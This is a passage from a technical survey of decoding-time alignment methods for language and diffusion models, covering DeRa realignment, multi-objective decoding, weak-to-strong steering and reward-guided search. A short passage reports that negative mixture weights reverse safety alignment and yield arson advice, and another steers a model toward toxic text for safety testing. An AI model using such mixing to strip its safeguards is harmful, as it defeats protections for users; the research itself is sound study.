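1. It takes ten likely next tokens from the aligned model.
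2. The aligned model completes the answer once after each of them.
3. The reward model scores the ten complete answers.
4. The program multiplies each token's probability under the aligned model by exp(score/β′), rescales, and picks a token.

The number β′ is a second regularisation strength, which limits how far each token's distribution moves from the aligned model's.

In the previous section's example, controlled decoding rates both the risky and the safe opening at 1, although the risky one could lead to an ending with a reward of 2. A model aligned with β = 1 usually produces that ending, so direct transfer rates the risky opening at 1.76 on average.

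The indirect form is for cases where the available model q₀ was aligned with some other reward r₀. The distribution for the target reward r is then

q ∝ q₀ · exp((r − r₀)/β)

because the factor exp(r₀/β) contained in q₀ cancels. For instance, the aligned model in the three-answer example has probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. If the new rewards are 0, 2 and 0, the differences from the old ones are 0, 1 and −2. Multiplying by their exponentials and rescaling gives 0.21, 0.76 and 0.03, the same as tilting the base model by the new reward directly. If r₀ is unknown, the implicit reward can replace it.

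In practice, Transfer Q* draws completions from q₀ and weights each by the ratio of q to q₀. The weights become very uneven when the two rewards conflict. In this small example, B gets 20 times the weight of C. With only one completion per candidate token, the estimates can be very noisy.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove a bound for the direct form, on the assumption that the aligned model is exactly the tilted distribution. It limits how far the expected reward can fall below the highest achievable:

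shortfall ≤ β · KL(best ‖ base) − a term that is never negative

"Best" is the distribution that always gives the highest-scoring answer, so its KL divergence from the base model is minus the logarithm of that answer's base probability. In the three-answer example, this is 2.30. With β = 1, the bound's first term therefore allows a shortfall of 2.30, although even the worst possible method falls short by only 2. For a hundred-token answer, the divergence could easily be 100, so the bound is useful only if β is very small.

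A second bound limits the KL divergence from the base model to (1/β + T/β′) times the maximum reward, where T is the answer's length in tokens. The experiments used β′ = 1 and allowed answers of up to 2,048 tokens. At that length, the limit is more than 2,000 times the maximum reward.

The experimental results are stronger. Transfer Q* had the highest average reward in all six combinations of models and data, up to 1.45 times that of controlled decoding. In three of these settings, GPT-4 compared answers to 300 prompts and rated the Transfer Q* answer at least as good as controlled decoding's 65% to 67% of the time. Against ARGS, the figures were 72% to 87% when ARGS steered the unaligned model and 68% to 74% when it steered the aligned one. All these percentages include ties. The code for controlled decoding was not available, so that baseline was only an approximation without a trained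 scorer. In tests with mismatched rewards, the indirect form got the highest average reward and the direct form did poorly.

Xu and colleagues object to the computation this takes. Ten completions for every token of a 100-token answer amount to about 50,000 generated tokens.

### Changing the strength of alignment

Developers choose β before they align a model, and trying another value normally means training again. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced DeRa, a method that uses only one aligned model and its base to approximate models aligned with other values of β.

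Let q be the model aligned with strength β, so that q/p is proportional to exp(r/β). To make the alignment w times as strong, replace β with β/w:

p · exp(w · r/β) = p · (exp(r/β))ʷ ∝ p · (q/p)ʷ = p¹⁻ʷ · qʷ

The unknown Z is the same for every answer, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled. The result is a geometric mixture of the two models, where w = 0 gives the base model and w = 1 gives the aligned model. Setting w to 0.5 doubles β, while setting it to 2 halves β and aligns the model more strongly than the developers' training did.

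In the three-answer example, an equal mix takes the square roots of 0.60 × 0.28, 0.30 × 0.38 and 0.10 × 0.34, which are 0.41, 0.34 and 0.19. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20, exactly the solution for β = 2. An ordinary average would give 0.44, 0.34 and 0.22, which isn't a tilted distribution for this reward at any β.

This is exact for whole answers, but a program generates one token at a time. DeRa therefore mixes the next-token distributions using w · (aligned logits) + (1 − w) · (base logits) and rescales the weights to add up to 1 at each token, which introduces an error. With w = 0.5, the mixed weights of the two endings after "Yes" add up to 0.90, and the program scales them up to 1. The only ending after "No" already has a weight of 1. The exact mixture would multiply the weight of "Yes" by 0.90 before choosing the first token, but computing that number for real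 text would require summing over every possible continuation.

| Mixture | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.5, whole answers | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| w = 0.5, token by token | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| w = 2, whole answers | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 |
| w = 2, token by token | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 1.43 |

The error is small at w = 0.5, between the two models, but large at w = 2, where the sum after "Yes" is 2.37. Ignoring this sum makes the program choose "No" far too often.

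Liu and colleagues compared DeRa with retraining. They aligned a summarisation model with β = 0.1, used DeRa to approximate values from 0.2 down to 0.01, and trained a separate model at each of those values. Google's PaLM 2 judged the summaries of 1,000 Reddit posts. Realigned and retrained models had similar win rates, even for w above 1, and both showed that the original β had been too large. Liu and colleagues also measured how often a model gave the summary people preferred a higher average log-probability per token than the other summary. DeRa matched retraining less closely on this measure, and the gap grew with w.

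Setting w very high also damaged the text. When asked how to make a fake credit card, the chat model Zephyr gave instructions at w = 0 and refused clearly at w = 1. At w = 10 it still refused, but ran words together. When the task was to rewrite arguments as prose, w = 2 reduced invented content, but w = 5 led the model to copy the arguments word for word and add stray numbers.

DeRa needs two models in memory and about twice the generation time. Liu and colleagues suggest using it to find a good β and then retraining once at that value. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) skips the search for a new β and trains a model to reproduce the mixed distribution, so only one model has to run afterwards.

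### Mixing several rewards

The derivation extends to several rewards. Suppose q₁ and q₂ share a base and a β but were aligned with different rewards, r₁ and r₂. Tilting the base model by w₁ · r₁ + w₂ · r₂ gives

log q = (1 − w₁ − w₂) · log p + w₁ · log q₁ + w₂ · log q₂ + constant

If the weights add up to 1, the base model cancels out. Liu and colleagues gave the general formula in an appendix to the DeRa paper. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, developed it into multi-objective decoding, which picks the token with the highest weighted sum of log-probabilities. They also extended the theory to measures of distance other than KL divergence. They describe the method as the first to decode towards several objectives at once, although Mitchell and colleagues had mixed implicit rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness eight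 months earlier.

With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, multi-objective decoding achieved 12.8% more reward than averaging the parameters of the three models. Retraining did better when balancing harmlessness with humour, but every new balance needed another training run.

The method can also combine models of different sizes. Shi and colleagues mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the mixture solved 45% of the coding problems, compared with 42% for the coding model alone, and was also better at arithmetic and less toxic. With equal weights, however, it solved only 22%, fewer than any of the three models alone, so a user has to test the weights.

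Negative weights can also reverse the alignment. Giving one model a weight of 5 and a safer one a weight of −4 produced enthusiastic advice on arson. This didn't require training a harmful model, because the difference between the two existing models already contained the harmful direction.

Shi and colleagues bound the loss from imperfectly aligned models by 2 · exp(C) · L, where L is the largest error in the log-probability of any whole answer and C limits the KL divergence of the base model from the aligned ones. If errors of 0.01 per token add up over 100 tokens, L is 1, and with C = 3 the bound is about 40. The bound is therefore too loose to guarantee much for long answers. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing token by token may make the results worse.

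GenARM handles several rewards in the same way, with one reward model for each. Its successor *PARM* (2025) uses a single reward model that takes the user's preferences into account. According to *UniARM* (2026), PARM mixes preference-specific parameters inside that model, whereas GenARM mixes the outputs of separate models.

Neither approach removes the conflict between objectives. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) adjusts the weights during generation to protect whichever objective is doing worst. In a test with up to ten objectives, this consistently beat using equal weights, but the worst objective's reward still fell under both methods as the number of objectives grew.

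### Vocabularies and weak guides

Methods that add logits require all the models to share a vocabulary, because each position in the logits must stand for the same token. This rules out many pairs of models from different companies, and even some from the same company, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3. Weak-to-strong search avoids the problem by scoring text, but it has to generate several candidates.

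Ratios of small probabilities are also unreliable. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a hundred million, the ratio is 100, but it may reflect only noise. DExperts removes tokens that have low probability under the base model before it applies the ratio. Mitchell and colleagues tried ignoring the ratio for tokens that have low probability under the small tuned model. A mild version of this filter reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but stricter versions raised them to about 0.35.

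A more basic problem is that a small pair scores unfinished text by how the small model would finish it. Suppose a larger base model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Tilting it with β = 1 should give 0.05, 0.36 and 0.59, but steering it token by token with the small pair from the running example gives 0.03, 0.59 and 0.38. The pair has the correct reward for every whole answer, but it lowers the probability of "Yes" because the small base model usually continues that word into the bad answer A. The large model usually continues it into the excellent answer C, so the probability of "Yes" should rise from 0.50 to 0.64, but it falls to 0.41. Weak-to-strong search would make the same mistake if it kept only one opening, but keeping both until the answers are complete would correct it.

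Real pairs of small models also lack skills that the large model could use. In the proxy-tuning experiments, a 7-billion-parameter coding model solved 68.9% of a set of Python problems within ten attempts. When it was used to steer larger Llama 2 models, the 13-billion-parameter model solved 65.7% and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 70.7%. A directly tuned 70-billion-parameter model solved 89.2%. On a second set of problems, both steered models did worse than the small coding model alone. Liu and colleagues suspect that more general pretraining adds little once a model has specialised. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether their search would help on reasoning or coding tasks, where answers are right or wrong.

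The guide must also be reliable on the larger model's unfinished output when the models generate images instead of text. Xie and colleagues, who cite most of these methods as predecessors of their own work, rely on a pair of small models only where the larger model's noisy images fall within the range that the pair has learned.

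## Search over noise and denoising steps in diffusion models, 2024 to 2026

From August 2024, several groups working on diffusion models turned from gradients to search, in which a program generates several candidates, scores them, and continues from the best ones. Search needs only the reward's value, not its gradient, so the reward can be a file size or the output of a physics simulator. Language-model researchers had been selecting candidates with learned rewards since 2020, so their influence is plausible, but the diffusion papers name different sources for their ideas.

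### Choosing among next steps

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding*, wanted to use rewards from biology and chemistry, such as docking programs that simulate how tightly a molecule binds to a protein. Their method, SVDD, does the following at every denoising step:

1. The base model draws M possible next states from the current noisy one.
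2. A value function v scores each of them.
3. The program picks one with probability proportional to exp(v/β) and drops the rest.

With exact soft values and a very large M, SVDD would sample from the tilted distribution. In practice, Li and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 candidates and usually set β to 0, which makes SVDD a greedy search for high reward that always keeps the candidate with the highest value.

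Li and colleagues estimate the value in two ways. SVDD-MC trains a network to predict the final reward from a noisy state, using complete runs of the base model as training data. FUDGE and controlled decoding use the same kind of training for unfinished text. SVDD-PM needs no training and applies the reward to the predicted clean sample. Li and colleagues also considered learning values from the network's own predictions one step later, as the CD-Q version of controlled decoding does, but found training on complete runs more stable. By contrast, Mudgal and colleagues had found that CD-Q did much better on reply length.

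The table shows median rewards from their experiments, where higher is better. The images come from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 denoising steps, and the compressibility reward is the negative file size. The docking score is for the protein PARP1. Enhancers are stretches of DNA that increase gene activity, and a separate network predicts their strength. Li and colleagues gave best-of-N about the same computing time as SVDD.

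| Method | Compressibility | Aesthetic score | Docking score | Enhancer activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −101.4 | 5.62 | 7.15 | 0.12 |
| Best-of-N | −71.2 | 6.11 | 10.00 | 1.81 |
| Diffusion posterior sampling | −60.1 | 5.61 | 7.35 | 3.78 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | −59.7 | 6.02 | 6.90 | 4.28 |
| SVDD-MC | −54.3 | 5.70 | 12.00 | 5.07 |
| SVDD-PM | −51.1 | 6.14 | 11.40 | 5.35 |

SVDD's advantage depends heavily on the task. On aesthetic scores, best-of-N did almost as well as SVDD-PM. SVDD-MC barely improved on the base model, presumably because its value network had learned little. On enhancers, where the base model rarely produces a strong sequence, SVDD-PM's median was about three times that of best-of-N.

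SVDD resembles sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), but it chooses only among candidates drawn from the same parent. SMC selects from all the particles in a batch, so the descendants of one particle can replace the rest. When Li and colleagues asked for a picture of a cat, SMC with 60 particles produced mostly similar images, while separate SVDD runs with 20 candidates per step produced varied ones. The paper on Feynman–Kac steering, a later SMC method, argues the opposite, that SVDD reduces diversity by continuing from a single state at every step. Both can be true, because separate SVDD runs stay independent of each other but each run discards nearly all the alternatives it generates.

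Li and colleagues say that work on fine-tuning diffusion models with reinforcement learning inspired SVDD. That work had stated the exact rule for each denoising step, and they turned it into a method that needs no fine-tuning. In an appendix, they list FUDGE, controlled decoding and twisted SMC as similar methods for text, and write that, to their knowledge, nobody had extended such methods to diffusion models. They also thank Christian Naesseth, a developer of the twisted diffusion sampler, for pointing out that SVDD is close to nested SMC, which he helped develop in 2015.

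### Selecting after a block of steps

The clearest case of borrowing is CoDe, short for controlled denoising, from February 2025. Singh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *CoDe*, write that they drew inspiration from blockwise controlled decoding in language models. Ahmad Beirami is an author of both papers. CoDe works as follows:

1. Starting from the current noisy image, the base model runs N independent continuations of B denoising steps each.
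2. The program computes the predicted clean sample for each result and applies the reward to it.
3. It keeps the noisy image with the highest score and repeats until the image is finished.

This is Mudgal and colleagues' procedure, except that it uses denoising steps instead of tokens and the reward of the predicted clean sample instead of the trained prefix scorer. The step-by-step objective and its solution are the same.

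The block length B connects CoDe to two other methods. If B equals T, the total number of denoising steps, every candidate runs all the way to a finished image, and CoDe returns the image with the highest reward. This is best-of-N, provided each candidate has its own starting noise. If B = 1, CoDe compares N possible next states after every step and keeps the one whose predicted clean sample scores highest, which is the selection rule of SVDD-PM with β = 0.

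Changing the block size B affects the number of reward evaluations but not the number of denoising steps. Suppose T = 500, N = 40 and B = 5. CoDe goes through 100 blocks of 40 × 5 = 200 denoising steps each, for a total of 20,000, the same as best-of-40 (40 × 500). CoDe evaluates the reward 40 times per block, or 4,000 times in all, while best-of-40 evaluates it only 40 times. With B = 1, CoDe would evaluate the reward 20,000 times.

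CoDe took 489 seconds per image in Singh and colleagues' measurements, compared with 267 for best-of-N and 1,399 for SVDD-PM, although they describe CoDe as faster than best-of-N. SVDD-PM's extra time over best-of-N was about five times CoDe's, as expected if reward evaluations caused the difference and CoDe's blocks were five steps long. CoDe can still save time over best-of-N if it reaches the same result with fewer candidates.

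One test used two-dimensional points, with a base distribution of three overlapping clusters and a reward that peaked well away from them. With 2 to 10 candidates, CoDe reached the same trade-off between win rate and KL divergence as best-of-N did with 30 to 500. SVDD got high rewards but moved much further from the base model, even with two candidates. In a related test where the reward peak moved steadily further away, the variance of SVDD's samples fell to about 0.0001, so they had practically collapsed to a single point.

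The image results follow the same pattern. The table gives scores for making images easier to compress, relative to Stable Diffusion 1.5 without steering. A higher FID here means the images as a group are further from the base model's.

| Method | Reward | FID | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-N | 1.23 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| CoDe | 1.65 | 2.12 | 0.95 |
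| SVDD-PM | 1.83 | 2.86 | 0.88 |

Singh and colleagues also tested a version that starts from a partly noised reference image instead of pure noise. In that setting, CoDe got almost the same reward as SVDD-PM with less than half the KL divergence, until both began to over-optimise. CoDe was also competitive with methods that use gradients. Universal guidance raised aesthetic scores by 30% and CoDe by 27%, but universal guidance increased FID 7.5-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for CoDe.

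The best-of-N formula helps explain why frequent selection moves the images so far. With N = 40, each selection adds at most log 40 − 39/40 = 2.7 to the KL divergence. Best-of-40 selects once, CoDe with blocks of five selects 100 times, and SVDD selects 500 times, so their total divergences are at most 2.7, 271 and 1,357, respectively. The true divergences may be far smaller, because a finished image does not preserve every random choice made during denoising.

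Singh and colleagues also argue that blockwise selection is nearly optimal, citing a proof from language model theory by Yang and colleagues that best-of-N approaches the tilted distribution. That proof assumes long sequences of independently drawn tokens and an enormous N, and neither condition holds for a diffusion model. The experiments are better evidence for CoDe than this argument is.

### Potentials and resampling

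*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, January 2025) returns to SMC with Feynman–Kac steering, named after a mathematical framework for simulating rare events. The method scores its K particles at intervals with a function called a potential, then resamples them in proportion to their scores.

Suppose four particles have estimated rewards of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the potential is exp(reward/β) with β = 0.1, the value used in the paper's image experiments. The potentials are 148, 55, 7.4 and 2.7. On average, resampling produces 2.8 copies of the best particle and one of the second-best, and the other two usually disappear. The copies then diverge because the sampler adds fresh noise at each step.

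The twisted diffusion sampler uses one particular potential, the exponential of the change in estimated reward. Singhal and colleagues point out that many others would work. The only requirement is that all the potentials along a path multiply to exp(r/β), where r is the reward of the finished image. Any choice that meets it gives exact samples from the tilted distribution as K grows, but with few particles the choice matters. They compare three:

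- The difference potential is exp((new estimate − previous estimate)/β), which favours particles whose estimated reward is rising.
- The max potential is exp(highest estimate so far/β), which favours particles that have looked good at any point.
- The sum potential is exp(sum of all estimates so far/β), which favours particles that have looked good throughout.

With the max and sum potentials, the last step divides by all the earlier potentials so that the product comes out right.

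The difference potential can give too little weight to high-reward particles when the reward has a maximum. Suppose one particle's estimate stays at 1.8 between two checks, close to the maximum of 2, while another's rises from 0 to 0.5. With β = 0.1, the difference potential gives the second particle e⁵, or 148, times the weight of the first. In theory, the first particle already received extra copies when it reached 1.8, but a population of four cannot preserve that advantage reliably. The max potential instead gives the first particle e¹³, or about 440,000, times the weight of the second. It gave the best prompt fidelity for every model tested, although it made the particles less varied.

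In the image experiments, the program resampled only once every 20 steps in a 100-step run. Singhal and colleagues explain that an image changes little in one step, so waiting gives the particles time to diverge and requires fewer reward evaluations. CoDe's blocks have the same benefit. At the end, the program returns the particle with the highest reward. This adds a round of best-of-K, so the result is no longer a sample from the tilted distribution.

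The table shows scores on GenEval, which measures how faithfully images follow their prompts. The program steered generation with a different measure, the human-preference model ImageReward, so higher GenEval scores are unlikely to come only from exploiting the reward model.

| Model | One image | Best-of-4 | Feynman–Kac steering, 4 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (0.8 billion parameters) | 0.510 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
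| SDXL (2.6 billion) | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| SDXL fine-tuned with DPO (2.6 billion) | 0.581 | – | 0.676 |

The steered 0.8-billion-parameter model scored 0.629, compared with 0.581 for the fine-tuned 2.6-billion-parameter model. It took 9.1 seconds, compared with 11.5 for SDXL. But best-of-4 on the small model had already reached 0.617, so about nine tenths of the improvement came from choosing among four images and the rest from resampling. Steering also improved the fine-tuned model, so developers with the resources for both methods have a reason to combine them.

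Resampling matters more when the target is rare. Singhal and colleagues also steered a text diffusion model to find toxic outputs for safety testing. The model produced toxic text 0.3% of the time without steering and 64.7% of the time with eight particles. Best-of-8, which draws eight independent samples, could have reached only about 2%.

Singhal and colleagues again credit mostly sources outside language modelling. Their algorithm comes from rare-event simulation, and they present the twisted diffusion sampler and SVDD as special cases. For the tilted distribution, however, they cite Korbak and colleagues' paper on language models. They mention SMC for text mainly as a contrast, because it needs a short look-ahead or a trained value function, while users of a diffusion model can apply an existing reward model to its predictions.

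### Searching for better noise

Users of diffusion models have always been able to use more computation on an image by adding denoising steps, but the benefit usually levels off after a few dozen. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (January 2025) asked whether search could make better use of the extra computation. They say they were inspired by work on giving language models more computation when they answer, and they take from it the division into verifiers, which score candidates, and algorithms, which find new ones.

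Ma and colleagues mostly use a noiseless sampler, so looking for a better image means looking for a better starting noise. They compare three algorithms:

- **Random search** draws many starting noises, generates an image from each, and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. This is best-of-N.
- **Zero-order search** starts from one random noise, tries N others at a fixed small distance from it, and moves to the best. It then repeats the process from there. The name refers to optimisation without gradients.
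- **Search over paths** works on partly denoised images. It denoises N images to an intermediate level, adds fresh noise to each in M different ways, and denoises the results to a slightly cleaner level than before. The verifier scores their predicted clean samples, and the program keeps the top N and repeats.

Zero-order search relies on noise being continuous, so a small change to the noise keeps most of the image. The text methods in the previous sections have no equivalent because they choose among separate tokens or answers. Search over paths also revises earlier choices by adding noise back.

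As a proof of concept, Ma and colleagues first used verifiers that selected images by the same measures used to evaluate the final results. They then used networks that a real user would have, including CLIP, ImageReward and a predictor of aesthetic ratings. They also combined these three by averaging each image's rank across them.

In the paper's plots, search kept improving results well after extra denoising steps stopped helping, both on ImageNet and with the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev. The text-to-image tests used 200 varied prompts, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash graded each image from 0 to 100. FLUX with its usual 30 steps averaged 84.3. With the combined verifier and a search budget of 2,880 passes through the network, random search reached 88.2, zero-order search 87.3 and search over paths 86.8. That budget is enough for random search to generate 96 complete images, so it used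 about 100 times the usual computation to gain about four points.

Smaller models gave better results for the computation they used. PixArt-Σ with search scored 85.6 while using about a tenth of the computation that FLUX needs for one image without search. But on ImageNet, search could not close the gap when a small model performed far worse than a larger one before search.

Random search, the simplest algorithm, got the highest verifier scores. Ma and colleagues attribute this to its ability to search anywhere, while the two local algorithms refine a few starting points that may be mediocre. For the same reason, random search exploits a verifier's biases sooner, a problem they call verifier hacking. On ImageNet, the local algorithms reduced the variety of images less and scored better on metrics that evaluate the images as a group.

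The choice of verifier also mattered. On a benchmark that checks whether an image matches its prompt, selecting with ImageReward raised the score for colours from 0.77 to 0.83 and for spatial relations from 0.24 to 0.32. Selecting with the aesthetic predictor lowered the score for textures from 0.63 to 0.58, because that predictor doesn't take the prompt as input.

### What changed in the move from text

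Uehara and colleagues match methods for diffusion models with methods for language models in a table. They pair SMC for diffusion with the work of Lew, Zhao and their colleagues; value-based selection with FUDGE, controlled decoding and ARGS; and gradient guidance with Plug and Play. They conclude that most guidance methods for diffusion models also work on language models.

The most useful difference is that a diffusion model's predicted clean sample provides a value estimate without extra training, while text methods usually need a trained value function. CoDe could therefore adopt blockwise selection from controlled decoding without the trained value function, which is the most difficult component of that method.

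Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, seem to say the reverse, writing that language models allow efficient evaluation of intermediate steps and that diffusion models do not directly allow it. The two claims probably concern different tasks. A checker can test each line of a mathematical solution before the language model writes the next, but an ordinary reward model gives little useful information about a noisy image until the diffusion network has cleaned it up. When the reward depends on the whole output, as with human preferences, diffusion models have the advantage because they can predict the clean sample at intermediate steps, and Zhang and colleagues use this prediction themselves.

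Diffusion states are also continuous, so the program can only compare a few candidates drawn from the base model instead of reweighting a whole vocabulary. But they allow the small adjustments that gradient guidance and zero-order search depend on. Uehara and colleagues write that gradient guidance has a firmer mathematical basis in diffusion models, where one can treat denoising as a continuous process in time.

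The user of a diffusion model fixes the number of denoising steps in advance, typically between 50 and 1,000 according to Uehara and colleagues. Every candidate therefore finishes at the same time, and a program can compare candidates at equal noise levels. Text answers, by contrast, vary in length, so after the same number of tokens one candidate may be complete while another is still near its beginning.

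The training-free value estimate is the weakest part of these methods. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen et al., 2025) tested it on simple two-dimensional data, where the true soft value of a noisy point could be estimated by denoising it to completion 1,000 times. The training-free predictions were fairly accurate near the end of denoising but essentially random near the start. Early selections by SVDD, CoDe or Feynman–Kac steering may therefore be little better than chance.

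Uehara and colleagues suggest denoising each candidate for a few more steps before scoring it. This makes the prediction more accurate, but each extra step requires another pass through the network for every candidate. Fully denoising every candidate would give the most accurate score but take too much computation.

### Learning from completed images

Diffusion Tree Sampling avoids the early predictions and learns from finished images instead. It builds a tree in which each node is a noisy image and each branch is a possible denoising step. To add a new image to the tree, the program does the following:

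1. **Selection:** it starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing each branch with probability proportional to exp(value/β).
2. **Expansion:** when it reaches a node that may have more branches, it draws a new one from the base model.
3. **Rollout:** it denoises the new branch to the end and stores the whole path in the tree.
4. **Backup:** it computes the reward of the finished image and updates the values of all the nodes above it with the soft Bellman equation.

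For example, if a noisy image has led to two finished images with rewards of 0 and 2, its soft value with β = 1 is log((1 + 7.39)/2) = 1.43. If a third image from the same noisy image gets a reward of 2, the soft value rises to 1.66. Rewards from finished images thus correct decisions at the highest noise levels, where predictions are worst. SVDD and Feynman–Kac steering discard this information after each run.

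Because the states are continuous, a node could have infinitely many branches. The program limits the number according to how often it has visited the node, so promising regions get more. Jain and colleagues prove that if the reward is bounded, the samples converge to the tilted distribution as the tree grows. A second version, Diffusion Tree Search, looks for a single high-reward image. It always follows the branch with the highest soft value plus a bonus for branches it has rarely tried.

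On handwritten digits and small photographs, Diffusion Tree Sampling matched the best competing method's FID with as little as a tenth of the computation. With a million passes through the network, its FID on single digits was 0.014, compared with 0.039 for DAS (a gradient-based SMC method) and 0.060 for Feynman–Kac steering. The gap was proportionally smaller on photographs, where its FID was 0.195 and that of DAS was 0.241. Jain and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the reward classifier, which was only about 85% accurate.

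Diffusion Tree Search matched best-of-N with up to five times less computation when Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated images from prompts. When the reward was an aesthetic score, Feynman–Kac steering scored higher at every compute budget, but its images drifted visibly from prompts that asked for simple animals, while those from Diffusion Tree Search still showed the animals. The researchers suspect that soft values partly protect Diffusion Tree Search from this drift, because they give little weight to high-reward images that the base model would very rarely generate.

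Some of these tests used 100,000 network passes for a single prompt, enough for 2,000 ordinary images at 50 steps each. The tree is worth this computation when the user keeps adding to it or wants many images from it, since drawing an existing image requires no further passes. Tree search is harder to parallelize than SMC because each round of selection depends on earlier results. Jain and colleagues partly solve this by processing nodes at the same noise level together.

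They credit Monte Carlo tree search as their inspiration, and that method is older than the work on either text or diffusion models. Researchers applied tree search to text first, and had combined it with a classifier by 2022. In an early 2025 survey, Uehara and colleagues noted that few researchers had tried tree search on diffusion models, in contrast to language models.

### Breadth-first and depth-first search

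Zhang and colleagues adapted search methods from artificial intelligence textbooks. Their breadth-first search denoises a group of images together and gives each one continuations in proportion to its score. With eight continuations to allocate and scores of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the four images get four, two, one and one. This is nearly the same as resampling in SMC, except that rounding replaces most of the randomness. If the sampler adds no noise while denoising, all continuations of one image would be identical, so the program only removes low-scoring images and never copies high-scoring ones.

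Depth-first search denoises one image at a time. When the score of the predicted clean image falls below the threshold for the current noise level, the search adds noise to return to an earlier level and denoises again, up to a fixed number of times. Difficult prompts trigger more of these attempts, so the method uses more computation on them without requiring an estimate of difficulty in advance, whereas best-of-N uses the same amount for easy and difficult prompts.

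Both searches choose between broad regions of possible images. To improve images within a region, Zhang and colleagues add a local search that follows the reward's gradient with added random noise. They prove that the self-recurrence used in universal guidance becomes Langevin dynamics, a standard sampling method, as the number of denoising steps goes to infinity. This gives a theoretical reason for self-recurrence, which Bansal and colleagues had introduced to repair artefacts.

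The researchers report that their breadth-first and depth-first methods consistently used computation more efficiently than best-of-N on images. They also applied the framework to planning routes through mazes and choosing actions for simulated robots. The search algorithms are classical, but in describing the framework's origins the researchers also discuss Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method by Yao and colleagues that used breadth-first and depth-first search to help language models reason.

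### Mutation and selection

Adding noise to a finished output and denoising it again also gives diffusion models a form of evolutionary search. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a set of designs, keeps the best, and repeats. Uehara and colleagues describe a version for diffusion models:

1. Take a finished design and add noise up to a chosen level k.
2. Denoise it again with any of the reward-guided methods, such as SVDD or SMC.
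3. Keep the designs that have high rewards and meet the user's constraints, then repeat.

The noise level k controls how much can change. A low k makes small edits, while the highest erases the original, so generation starts over. This control is useful in protein design, where engineers often need to improve an existing molecule without altering it much. Uehara and colleagues give the example of antibodies, for which designers typically allow only 5 to 10 mutations. The reward steers the changes, and the base model keeps each new version close to natural proteins, whereas random mutations would mostly produce implausible ones.

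A left-to-right language model has no natural way to do this, because it writes each token once. Masked language models, such as BERT, can do something similar by hiding some tokens and filling them in again. Uehara and colleagues point out that researchers had already developed decoding methods to refine the output of masked models, and suggest applying diffusion's reward-guided methods to these models too.

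## Moving alignment between diffusion models, 2025 and 2026

Search methods have to run the reward model for every new image. But an aligned diffusion model and its base together already encode the reward, as a pair of language models does, and researchers began using such pairs to steer image generation in May 2025. They first used them to change the strength of alignment and later to steer a large model with a small pair, the reverse of the order in which these uses appeared for text.

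### Changing the strength of alignment

In *Diffusion Blend*, Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025) set out to let users choose the regularisation strength β after training. They write that they took inspiration from earlier work on language models, including DeRa, which changes β for text by mixing the logits of an aligned model and its base model.

A diffusion model has no logits to mix. Its network instead determines the drift, which is the average movement of the noisy image over a short step. Cheng and colleagues show that alignment adds one term to the base model's drift, proportional to the gradient of V/β, where V is the soft value of the noisy image. Changing β changes V in a way nobody can compute, so they replace V with the ordinary expected reward, which doesn't depend on β. Making the alignment w times as strong then just multiplies the extra term by w:

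steered drift = (1 − w) · base drift + w · aligned drift

Controlled decoding also uses the expected reward instead of the soft value. Cheng and colleagues bound the resulting error and warn that the method might fail if the user greatly lowers β.

They tested the formula on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which they had fine-tuned with β = 0.1 to raise ImageReward scores on 25 prompts about coloured objects. On new prompts, the average reward closely followed that of models retrained for each strength. Sometimes a weight above 1 gave an object the right colour when the retrained model did not.

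In August 2025, Jin and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning guidance. Xie and colleagues describe it as combining a model trained by reinforcement learning with its own base to control the strength of alignment. For a flow model, the rule is

steered velocity = base velocity + w · (aligned velocity − base velocity)

which is the same mixture as before. Classifier-free guidance also has this form, with predictions made with and without a label in place of the aligned and base velocities. Someone who worked only on images could therefore have arrived at the formula without knowing about DeRa.

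*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, January 2026) describes its method as an extension of DeRa from language to diffusion models. As with text, the ideal result is the geometric mixture p¹⁻ʷ · qʷ of the base distribution p and the aligned distribution q over finished images. Computing it would require accounting for every intermediate noisy image, so Manujith and colleagues instead mix the two models' distributions at each denoising step.

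Suppose the base model's next step is a bell curve with centre μ₁ and variance σ², and the aligned model's has centre μ₂ and the same variance, which the noise schedule sets. Raising a bell curve to a power multiplies its exponent by that power, so the mixture is proportional to

exp(−[(1 − w) · (x − μ₁)² + w · (x − μ₂)²] / 2σ²)

Completing the square turns the bracket into

(x − μ)² + w(1 − w) · (μ₁ − μ₂)², where μ = (1 − w) · μ₁ + w · μ₂

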